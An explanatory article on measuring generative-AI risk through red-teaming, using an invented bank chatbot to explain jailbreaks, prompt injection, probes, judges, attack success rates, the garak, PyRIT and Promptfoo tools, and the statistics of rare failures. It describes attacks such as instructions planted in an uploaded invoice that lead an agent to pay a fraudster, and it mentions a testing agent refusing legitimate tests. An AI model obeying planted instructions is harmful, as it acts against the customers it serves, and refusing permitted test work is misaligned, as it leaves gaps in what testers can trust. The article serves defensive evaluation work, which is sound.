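# Red-Teaming and Probing Generative AI to Measure Risk: Scores, Heat Maps, Model Comparisons and Automatic Mitigation

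## What is red-teaming of generative AI, and why turn it into numbers?

Red-teaming of generative AI means trying to make an AI system fail, so that the people responsible for it learn of the failure before someone exploits it. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or code on request, and much of the work on red-teaming concerns large language models, which produce text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The attackers may be people, software or both.

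The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the US simulated Soviet threats during the Cold War. It later spread to computer security, and from there to AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held up to that point.

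### A chatbot with access to account records

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. The bank and all figures about it are invented. The bank rents a language model from an AI developer and adds written instructions to keep to banking and to discuss an account only with its owner. It also lets the model look up account records with a tool and read documents that customers upload. Before a reply reaches the customer, a filter checks it and blocks anything that looks like someone else's account number. This filter is an example of a guardrail, which is a filter or rule outside the model that blocks or changes inputs or outputs.

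The target of a test is the system the testers attack, including its settings, instructions, filters and tools. Here that should be the whole chatbot, which becomes a new target if the bank changes its filter. The bare model, tested through the developer's own interface, is a different target. Testing it may understate the chatbot's risk, because the bare model cannot leak records it has no means of reading, or overstate it, because the bare model may produce text that the bank's filter would have stopped.

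In a jailbreak, a customer gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as helping to plan a fraud. In prompt injection, the malicious instructions are in material the system reads. For example, a fraudster might plant instructions in a document that an innocent customer uploads for a summary, and the chatbot may follow them against the customer's interest. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any disguised malicious instructions, and calls the planted kind "indirect". The bank has reason to name the planted kind separately, because its victim is the customer using the chatbot.

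Which attacks are worth testing depends on the threat model, a description of who the attackers are, what they want, what access they have, and how much effort they can put in. One threat model for the bank describes a logged-in customer who wants other people's records, has a few free evenings, and can use only the chat window. Another describes a prankster who wants an embarrassing screenshot. Neither can inspect the model's internal parameters, so the bank learns little about either from testing an attack that needs such access.

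To test whether the chatbot leaks records, the bank needs a probe, which is a set of test inputs, or a program that generates them, aimed at one kind of failure. It also needs a judge to decide whether each response counts as a failure. The judge can be a simple rule, a trained classifier, a second language model with written criteria, or a person. The choice of judge can change the result. If the chatbot agrees to reveal a stranger's balance and then makes one up, a judge that only looks for refusals counts a successful attack, while one that compares the reply with the real record does not. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found the same split among eight judges from published research. Some count any response that does not refuse, and others count only output that could plausibly cause harm.

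The judge needs a policy to apply. Recommending a competitor's savings account is a failure for a bank's chatbot but good service from a general assistant. In the paper that introduced the open-source scanner *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) even argue that a model without a policy has no failure mode.

The target, probe and judge together determine the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful. The two denominators can give very different figures. If the bank's testers make five attempts at each of 200 goals, they make 1,000 attempts in total. If 30 of those attempts succeed, spread over 20 goals, the success rate is 3% of attempts but 10% of goals.

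### Red-teaming, probing and benchmarking

People use "red-teaming" for several activities that produce different kinds of evidence. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) points to significant open questions about what the term means, and official definitions don't settle them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products", which makes red-teaming and probing sound like the same thing. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, adopts this wording.

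Open-ended red-teaming looks for failures nobody has thought of yet. The bank might give five people a week with the chatbot and a loose brief. One of them notices that when the chatbot summarises a form for a joint account, it mentions the other holder's private overdraft, which no existing test checked for. The week produces a transcript and an explanation. A failure rate would mean little, because good testers drop approaches that aren't working and spend their time on the ones that are.

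Probing repeats known tests. The bank turns the overdraft leak into a set of inputs with a judge attached and runs the set whenever anything changes. The result is a rate, for this target under this probe. Probing can go on for years without turning up a kind of failure that no one put on the list. (Software blurs the line somewhat: garak includes a probe that composes new inputs in response to the target's replies, though someone has still chosen in advance the failure it aims at.)

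Safety benchmarking scores several models on the same inputs, with the same judge and rules, so that the scores can be compared. It can help the bank shortlist models before it builds anything, but a public benchmark contains nothing about joint-account forms.

The same list of prompts can serve as a probe or a benchmark, depending on whether the whole procedure is held constant across models. Derczynski and colleagues insist that garak results should not serve as a benchmark. Users customise each run, so outputs should differ between contexts, and they argue that a security assessment reduced to success rates loses the exploratory purpose of red-teaming. This is a good objection to treating a rate as a verdict on security, but a weaker one when a team runs one unchanged configuration twice on its own product to find out whether last week's change made things worse. Common prompt sets also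 serve a purpose that exploration cannot, because they make models easy to compare, as *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges, drawing on work at Microsoft.

### From collections of failures to rates

Early evidence of chatbots misbehaving came from individual incidents. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. An incident like this proves that a failure can happen, but not how often. Frequency matters with a generative model because the same input can produce a harmless reply nine times and a harmful one the tenth.

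Two papers from 2022 show the move to counting failures, though the models they tested are now outdated. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind automated the whole exercise. One language model wrote questions, a target chatbot with 280 billion parameters replied, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7% of attempts.

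The team then trained the attacking model, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. Against the same chatbot, with the same classifier scoring the replies, the most aggressive version succeeded on more than 40% of attempts. It had found one pattern that worked and kept using it, so 78% of its questions shared a single word. The chatbot's failure rate therefore depended on how it was questioned, and was more than ten times higher under an attacker trained against it than under casual questioning. Perez and colleagues also cautioned that when no test case draws out harmful behaviour, that is evidence of low risk only for the kind of cases tested.

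*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports 38,961 conversations in which 324 US crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the success of the attack from 0 to 4. By these self-ratings, about 35% of the attacks succeeded. That figure pools twelve targets (four types of model in three sizes), and close to half of the attacks went to one of them. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and reviewers who re-rated 1,000 of the transcripts often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and at most 0.55 on a yes-or-no rating.

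The comparisons between models are more informative than the 35% figure. Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards replies that people prefer, an automatic harmfulness model's scores showed that larger ones were harder to attack. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Giving a model a prompt full of examples of good behaviour, which takes much less effort, made no discernible difference, although the same group had found it effective in earlier tests with a static test set. The researchers suggest that fixed prompts may be less adversarial than people in conversation. The hardest models to attack were those that generated sixteen replies and offered only the two least harmful, but they tended to stay harmless by being evasive, a drawback that an attack success rate does not measure.

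Rates have since become the normal way to report results. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major research venues and found an attack success rate in 66 of them. But only five of the papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none.

### Failure rate and risk

These rates differ from risk, although organisations often present them as measurements of it. Risk has a fairly settled meaning. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its volume on generative AI, describes it as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) likewise combines the probability of harm with its severity.

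An attack success rate measures neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm. It estimates P(failure | attack of this kind), the probability that the target fails when someone attacks it in this way. The likelihood of harm also depends on how often such attacks occur and whether a failure leads to harm. The test doesn't measure how often attacks occur, since the bank's testers made 1,000 attempts because their budget covered that many. Severity depends on the damage done and who suffers it.

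Suppose the bank's chatbot swears in 25% of attempts to make it do so and reveals another customer's records in 1% of attempts to extract them. These rates don't measure how much harm each failure does. A rude reply gives a prankster a screenshot, while a leaked record gives a thief material for fraud and the bank a legal problem. The rates also don't show which attack will be more common. In 2022, Perez and colleagues advised developers to examine small groups of failures as closely as large ones, because a failure that is rare among generated test cases may be frequent once the system is in use.

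The missing terms are hard to fill in. NIST says that some risks of generative AI are unknown, and that others are difficult to estimate because users, uses, inputs and outputs vary so widely. It adds that outsiders see little of the training data and that the science of AI measurement is immature. The failure rate is still useful because an organisation can measure it with attackers it controls, before any real attacker appears.

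### What organisations do with the numbers

The most consequential use is in deciding whether to release the system. The bank might keep the chatbot offline until the probes for leaked records produce no confirmed failure in 1,000 attempts. The difference between failure rate and risk matters most here, because setting any such threshold means judging, even if only implicitly, how many attacks will come and how much harm a leak would do.

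To choose between two models, the bank can put both behind the same instructions, tools and filter and run the same probes on each. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn against comparing a chatbot's rate with one that another company publishes for a different product. Their example is a banking chatbot, for which probes unrelated to banking can produce a misleading rate.

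The bank will also want to track versions. Its supplier updates the model, its own staff rewrite the instructions, and each change may reopen an old vulnerability. It therefore makes sense to run the same probes in the development pipeline, which is one of the uses Derczynski and colleagues propose for garak. This use probably needs the least accuracy from the scores, because a judge with a steady bias distorts a trend less than an absolute level. But a fixed list of probes becomes outdated as developers learn to fix the problems on it, so scores can keep improving while the list represents real attacks less and less.

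Finally, the numbers help engineers decide what to fix. A high rate on one probe shows the bank's engineers where to look, though they need the transcripts to know what to change. Both 2022 teams used their results this way. Perez and colleagues used the failures they found to identify training examples to remove, changes to the chatbot's prompt and phrases to block. Ganguli and colleagues used the crowdworkers' choices to train safer models, which the crowdworkers then attacked. Testing with new attacks matters because if the bank's engineers fixed their chatbot against a list of attacks and measured it again on the same list, the rate would very likely fall, even if a thief with a new attack could get in as easily as before.

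## How does an automated scan produce a score?

Software runs every step of an automated scan, from the first prompt to the final count. Derczynski and colleagues modelled NVIDIA's scanner garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit) on Nmap, a network scanner that sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses what comes back. Similarly, garak sends prompts to a model and analyses its replies.

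### One scan, step by step

The tester first connects garak to the target. garak can load a model on the tester's machine, call a model through its developer's interface, or send requests to any web address that accepts and returns text. For a web address, the tester supplies the address, an access key, and the name of the field that contains the reply. The bank should use this last option so that garak tests the finished chatbot. If the bank connects garak to the rented model instead, it also has to supply its own instructions, because the default in garak's configuration is the placeholder "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt".

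The tester then selects probes. Some contain requests for malicious code, some hide a request in an unusual encoding, and some check whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, whose names a criminal could register. garak's maintainers estimate that a default run sends 80,000 or more requests, which can take days or even weeks if they are sent one at a time, so the bank would do better to choose the few probes that fit its threat models and write its own for the joint-account leak.

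Garak's harness works through the probes one by one. For each probe, it runs the detectors that belong to it, which automatically judge the responses. The tester can also switch on "buffs", which alter prompts before garak sends them, for example by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back.

Because replies vary, garak sends each prompt several times, five by default. If a prompt succeeds on one try in five, a scan has an 80% chance of missing the problem when it sends the prompt once and a 33% chance when it sends it five times. Testers in a hurry can lower the number, but the maintainers recommend at least two.

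Detectors then check the responses. A keyword detector searches for specific strings, such as a phrase announcing that a jailbreak has worked. Other detectors are classifiers trained to recognise features such as toxic language. The detector for invented software packages looks up each package name in a public directory. To detect leaked records, the bank could plant fictitious customers in its test data and write a detector that searches each response for their account numbers, though this would miss a number spelled out in words. All detectors make errors, and garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* notes that the developers have checked only some of them against labelled responses.

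Each detector gives a response a value between 0 and 1, and by default garak counts a value of 0.5 or higher as a hit, meaning a successful attack. A tester can change this threshold, which can change the score even when the target stays the same.

Finally, garak calculates a pass rate for each pairing of probe and detector, leaving out responses that the detector couldn't score. The attack success rate is the percentage of scored responses that failed. garak's *Reading the results* describes a small 2023 scan of GPT-2, already an old model by then. One probe collected 20 responses. A detector for one type of profanity passed all 20, and a detector for another type passed 17, a failure rate of 15%. Both detectors scored the same 20 responses, so it would be a mistake to add the results up as 3 failures in 40.

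Garak prints PASS or FAIL beside each rate, and a single hit results in FAIL. A chatbot that leaks a record in one of 1,000 responses therefore gets the same label as one that leaks in 900.

### Nine per cent or 22.5 per cent?

In an invented example, the bank writes a probe of 40 prompts that try to extract another customer's records, and runs it with five responses per prompt. garak collects 200 responses, and the detector registers 18 hits, so the attack succeeded on 9% of responses. Those hits came from 9 of the 40 prompts, so 22.5% of the prompts worked at least once.

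The rate per response doesn't show how many prompts produced hits. Eighteen hits could have come from as few as 4 prompts (10% of the prompts) or as many as 18 (45%). If only a few prompts work, the bank's engineers probably have a narrow problem to fix, but if many do, the weakness is likely to be more general.

garak's *Reporting* describes a measure called hit@k, which connects the two rates. It estimates how likely a prompt is to succeed at least once in k tries. For a prompt with n responses, c of which are hits, the estimate is

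1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n contain no hit. garak calculates the estimate for each prompt and averages over all prompts. In the bank's scan, hit@1 is 9% and hit@5 is 22.5%. If each of the nine successful prompts had exactly two hits, hit@2 would be about 16% and hit@3 about 20%.

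garak's developers argue that the rate per response understates the danger, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. This is convincing for the logged-in customer with a few free evenings, who can paste the same prompt again and again. It is less convincing for a fraudster who plants instructions in a document that an innocent customer uploads once. If he picks one of the 40 prompts at random, his chance is closer to 9%.

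The rate per prompt also depends on the number of tries. If the bank collected ten responses per prompt instead of five, the rate would probably rise even if the chatbot had not changed. A rate of 22.5% therefore means little unless the report also gives the number of tries.

Neither rate shows whether the attack technique made any difference. If the chatbot gives out records to anyone who asks, a disguised request will succeed too. *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a check for this that garak's developers are building. The scanner first tests whether the target shows the unwanted behaviour without any attack. It also separates the behaviour from the attack technique, so that a tester can try one technique on many behaviours. As of July 2026, the developers called the feature experimental and incomplete.

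### From many rates to one score

A full scan gives the bank a long list of rates. garak saves a complete record of prompts, responses and detector results, a separate log of the hits, and a summary page. The summary page gives each result two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One reflects the pass rate, and the other compares it with the results of a reference set of models, which garak's *Calibration* describes.

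garak can also compress a whole run into one number. As garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains, it takes the lower of the two grades for each pairing of probe and detector and sorts the pairings into tiers by importance. It then calculates the harmonic mean of each of the top two tiers, a type of average that low values pull down sharply, and gives the top tier twice the weight of the next. Lower tiers don't count at all.

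Suppose the top tier has grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1. Their ordinary average is 4, but their harmonic mean is 2.5. If the second tier averages 4, the overall score is (2 × 2.5 + 4) / 3, or 3.0. The one bad result lowers the score, but a reader who sees only 3.0 can't tell whether one probe failed badly or all of them got middling grades. The developers call relying on the score instead of the full report "a security risk - without exceptions". They also warn that the same target with the same settings will probably score worse under a newer version of garak, so a drop after upgrading garak may not reflect any change in the chatbot.

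garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether its results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but the probes share no common scale, so comparing scores from different probes isn't meaningful. Grading a model against other models helps somewhat because it accounts for each probe's difficulty.

Derczynski and colleagues listed further limitations in 2024. They intended garak to support human assessment, because nobody can list every way a model might fail. Checking a detector's accuracy may require people to label new responses for each model, since new models produce new forms of output. garak also doesn't test for weaknesses elsewhere in the system, such as poor access controls. This is a serious gap for the bank, because a lookup tool that never checks who is logged in could expose records without any jailbreak. The probes were only in English in 2024, but garak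 now has settings for translating them into the target's language.

### Lists, attacking models and conversations

The bank's 40 prompts are a static test set. Derczynski and colleagues point out that a fixed set makes an audit brittle and covers only a small part of what users might type.

An attacking model can also write the prompts. It may write them all in advance, as DeepMind's did at first in its 2022 experiment, or revise each one based on the target's response. When it revises, the tester supplies a goal, such as obtaining a stranger's account balance, and the attacking model rewrites its prompt until it succeeds or runs out of tries. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one class of method that refines a prompt step by step and another that branches into several versions and drops the unpromising ones.

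The natural measure for such an attacker is the share of goals the attacker reaches within a fixed number of tries. As in DeepMind's experiment, this rate depends on both the attacker and the target.

A multi-turn attacker converses with the target, so it can start with harmless questions and build on the replies. garak includes a simple one. To make it, garak's developers took the red-teaming data that Ganguli and colleagues published in 2022 and trained GPT-2 on conversations in which people got a model to misbehave. The attacker takes the target's latest reply as input and produces the next message.

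In the 2024 tests of seven targets, a classifier judged 26.7% of the worst target's replies toxic, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4 and 1.0% for GPT-3.5, the best. These models are now outdated, and the samples were small. The paper gives the number of conversations per target as ten in one place and twenty in another, each with five replies, so the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may be only a couple of replies. The developers couldn't get full results for Cohere's models because the company's interface rejected the attacker's toxic prompts. They also expected the attacker's training data to lose its value, since other developers had used the same conversations to train their models to avoid toxic replies. garak therefore saves its successful attacks so that testers can retrain the attacker on them.

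Successes are also harder to count in a conversation. If the attacker succeeds on the fourth message, the tester can report one success in four replies or one success in one conversation. Only the per-conversation count would matter to a customer whose records leaked.

### garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

Two other open-source tools do similar work in different ways. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit from Microsoft's AI red team, is a set of components that security specialists use to build their own attacks. They choose an attack strategy, which may run over many turns, add converters that change the form of a prompt, and choose a scorer to judge the result. The scorer can give a yes or no, a category or a point on a scale. PyRIT also handles images, audio and video.

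Dheekonda and colleagues object that operators must know which attacks suit a target and how to combine the components. Dheekonda helped create PyRIT, so he knows it well, but he and his co-authors work for Dreadnode, a security company with a rival product. A specialist team with an unusual target may well benefit from having to choose each component.

Promptfoo is for developers building an application. They describe the target and the tests in a configuration file, and Promptfoo generates attacks, sends them and grades the replies. The file is stored with the application's code, so the same tests can run automatically whenever someone changes the application. Promptfoo also tests how well an application handles ordinary requests, so the bank could check in one run whether a new instruction stops leaks and whether the chatbot still answers questions about mortgages.

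Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) divides the tools in much the same way. It recommends garak for scanning a model broadly, PyRIT for red teams that want to script multi-turn attacks, and Promptfoo for testing an application on every release. The site based its comparison on the projects' own documents and announcements and hasn't tested the tools itself. The tools overlap, since garak can also test a complete application and has its own multi-turn attacker.

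OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. The deal had not closed at the time of the announcement, but by November Agent Security Index described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI. If the bank uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a competitor's, it is now relying on a tool owned by the maker of one of the models. OpenAI said it would continue the open-source project, and because the code is open, the bank can at least inspect the tests and the grading.

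### When the target can act

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sending messages or moving money. Testing one requires a different kind of judge, one that checks the agent's actions as well as its replies. Suppose the bank lets its chatbot make transfers, and a customer asks it to pay an invoice in which a fraudster has planted instructions. The chatbot could send the money to the fraudster and reply, "I have paid your invoice." A detector that reads only the reply would pass it, because the sentence looks harmless. The detector could also make the opposite error, flagging a reply in which the chatbot says it will follow the planted instructions when it then fails to make the transfer.

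The test therefore has to check whether the forbidden action occurred. Here, a program can compare the account balances and payments before and after the run. This is often easier than judging text, since a payment to the fraudster's account either exists or doesn't.

AgentDojo, a research benchmark from ETH Zurich for prompt-injection attacks and defences on agents, uses this design. Each attack test combines an ordinary user task with malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads during the task. The agent works in a simulated environment with made-up messages, files or accounts. Afterwards, code checks whether the attack achieved its goal and, separately, whether the agent completed the user's task. The second check matters because an agent that refused to open any document would resist every planted instruction but be useless.

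Checking actions can also miss attacks. The program that looks for a payment to the fraudster won't detect a chatbot putting the customer's address in the reference field of a legitimate payment. Someone has to decide in advance which changes are forbidden. The bank also needs a copy of its system with fake accounts that it can reset after each run, because a successful attack on the real system would move real money.

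### An agent that runs the tests

An agent can also do the tester's work. Dreadnode's system takes instructions in plain English, selects attacks and scorers from a catalogue, writes the test program, runs it, and sorts the results by severity. Dheekonda and colleagues tried it on Llama Scout, a model from Meta, with 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. They reported an attack success rate of 85%.

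The 85% figure probably overstates how often the attacks succeeded. It matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, where a finding is any attack that scored at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same results list only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 partial ones, with 253 refusals. Of the 573 findings, 152 scored below 0.5. The other 421 match the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined, so the 85% appears to include 152 attacks that the system classed as refusals. Without them the rate is 62.5%, and for full jailbreaks alone it is 59.5%.

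It is also unclear how the rates for individual attack types were calculated. Gradual escalation over a conversation and a graph-based search both reached 100%, and a tree-based search reached 96%. These rates can't average to 85%, so they must have a different denominator, perhaps goals instead of attacks. None of these figures is comparable with the bank's 9% of responses, because a single attack consisted of more than 11 trials on average.

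Another weakness is that the same model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so a mistake about what counts as success could affect both. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated scorers make mistakes, and their system lets people reclassify findings and then recalculates the rates. Reviewing the 232 findings labelled critical could easily take longer than the three-hour scan.

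Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier systems. The test also used only three of the system's more than 45 attack types. Dheekonda and colleagues say a comprehensive assessment takes days. They base their claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours on Dreadnode's own experience, and they haven't run a controlled comparison with expert operators.

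Finally, the agent sometimes refuses to run a test. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the underlying model may mistake a legitimate test for a harmful request, particularly on subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. The study used a Kimi model for this reason. An organisation using such an agent needs a list of the tests the agent declined to run, because a category with no recorded failures may be one it never tested.

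## How accurate is one attack success rate?

In the bank's invented scan, the chatbot failed on 18 of 200 responses, or 9%. A second scan with 40 new prompts of the same kind would probably give a different figure, because replies vary and the new prompts might be easier or harder to refuse. A confidence interval estimates how far the measured rate may be from the true one for this reason. For a proportion p from n independent trials, the usual 95% interval is

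p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The bank's margin of error is 4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 5% to 13%. If the bank repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. To halve the margin, the bank would need four times as many trials.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. The formula also fails when no attack succeeds. If 300 trials produce no successful attacks, p = 0 and the margin is also 0, which wrongly implies that the chatbot's true attack success rate is certain to be zero.

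For a clean test there is a better method, called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, one trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and 300 independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)^300. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So if 300 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If the bank keeps its chatbot offline until 1,000 attempts produce no confirmed failure, it can claim a failure rate below about 0.3%, provided the attempts are independent.

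### Five replies to the same prompt

The bank's attempts are not independent. Its 200 responses came from 40 prompts, with five responses to each. If one prompt's wording gets past the chatbot's defences, the five responses to it will tend to fail together, so the fifth adds little information to the first four. In the extreme case, each prompt either always works or never works, and the bank effectively has 40 observations instead of 200. In that case, a run of 1,000 attempts from 200 prompts with no successful attacks would support an upper bound of 1.5%, five times the 0.3% that the bank might claim.

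Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* gives the example of reading tests with several questions about one passage. It describes clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation within each cluster. When every prompt has the same number of replies, the bank can do much the same by calculating a failure rate for each prompt and treating the 40 rates as its data.

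This widens the interval more when the hits are concentrated in fewer prompts. If nine prompts had two hits each, the interval grows to between 4% and 14%. If all 18 hits came from four prompts, three that worked every time and one that worked three times in five, it runs from under 1% to almost 18%. In that case, the 200 responses give an estimate about as precise as 42 independent ones would.

A cluster bootstrap is another option. The bank draws 40 prompts at random from its 40, allowing repeats, keeps all five replies to each, and recalculates the failure rate. It repeats the whole process thousands of times and calculates the interval from the spread of the results. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) uses this method outside red-teaming. Its 154 test cases came from 24 source tables, so the bootstrap resamples whole tables.

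The clustering would matter less if the bank cared only about these 40 prompts, since repeated replies show how often a particular prompt works. But a thief will write his own prompts, and 200 different prompts with one reply each usually give a better estimate of how often those will work than 40 prompts with five replies each.

### Trying again

An attacker who fails can try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

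1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, this gives 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes the figure of 392 from a published jailbreak study that collected that many responses per prompt.

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. It won't if the bank locks an account after ten suspicious messages, or if the attacker learns from each refusal.

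Putting an average rate into the formula can also mislead. The bank's average was 9% of responses, which gives 38% for five attempts. But only 22.5% of the prompts in the scan worked within five tries, because most never worked at all. The 38% applies to a fraudster who picks one of the 40 prompts at random for each attempt, which gives him a better chance than repeating a single one.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

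Suppose the chatbot leaks a record once in 10,000 responses. The chance of seeing a leak in 300 trials is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%, so the bank will almost certainly get a clean test. If customers then send 100,000 messages that carry the same risk, the bank should expect ten leaks. That is consistent with the clean test, because its upper bound of 1% corresponds to about 1,000 leaks. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure.

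Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from a small test. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models. They note that a prompt the model has just refused may still work on a later try. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A developer who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs can calculate the chance of a specific output directly. Anyone else has to send the same prompt many times and count how often that output appears.

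Most of the risk often comes from the few most effective prompts, and a larger deployment will contain more effective ones than a small test did. The method extrapolates how quickly the best prompts improve as their number grows. It gives each prompt a score, ψ = −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. For the highest scores, the share S of prompts that score above ψ roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

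log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

The highest score among n prompts should be about equal to the score that a fraction 1/n of all prompts exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, set n to the number of prompts they expect in deployment, and convert the resulting score back into a probability. They justify the straight line with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that many distributions have tails of this form.

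In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt works once in a million tries and the one-in-1,000 prompt works once in 10,000. The number of tries per success falls from 10^6 to 10^4, so the exponent falls by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. On the fitted line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore one success in about 460 tries for the best of 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for the best of 100,000. Testers can thus forecast a prompt that works fairly often from a test in which no attack succeeded.

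In their main experiment, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024, now outdated, and their base models. The method used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also guessed too low in 72% of cases, against 34% for the new method, and a low guess makes a model look safer than it is.

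Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n different prompts succeeds when each is tried once. They used the repeated-attempts formula with a separate p for each prompt. With 1,000 test requests, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. They found that this chance could be high even when no single prompt worked often.

These experiments mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out paraphrases. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about when the best prompt's success rate would pass 50%.

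The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts, and that only their number changes. This is reasonable for customers whose questions next month will resemble this month's, but poor for a thief who studies the chatbot and adapts, a case Jones and colleagues say they didn't study. The line also depends on only ten points, comes without a margin of error, and may be wrong if the test was too small to reach the extreme tail. The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions a popular model handles.

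The bank would also have trouble detecting rare failures if it couldn't see the model's internal probabilities. If it sent each prompt 100 times, a prompt that works once in 10,000 tries would usually look the same as one that never works. If no prompt succeeded, the bank would have no data to fit a line to. The researchers had a milder version of this problem, so they raised the number of replies from 100 to 500 for substances where fewer than ten requests had ever worked. A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more is still much better than assuming the rate is zero because no attack succeeded in testing, but it is too rough for the bank to know whether to expect three leaks or thirty.

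### How a 2% failure rate becomes 6.7%

So far the judge has made no mistakes. A real judge makes two kinds, and its accuracy is best described by two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Every flag comes from one of these two groups, so, as Chouldechova and colleagues write it for attack success rates,

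observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In an invented scan of 10,000 responses, the true failure rate is 2%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The judge flags 180 of the 200 real failures and 490 of the 9,800 harmless responses, or 670 in total. The observed failure rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 27% of the flagged responses are real failures.

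This judge catches nine failures in ten and clears 19 harmless responses in 20. But harmless responses outnumber failures by 49 to 1, so the ones it wrongly flags outnumber the real failures. More trials won't correct this, since they only narrow the interval around the observed 6.7%. With the same judge, the observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below a third, and too low above that. A chatbot with a true rate of 90% would score 81.5%. Judge error therefore tends to make safe systems look worse and unsafe ones look better.

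### How often safety judges are wrong

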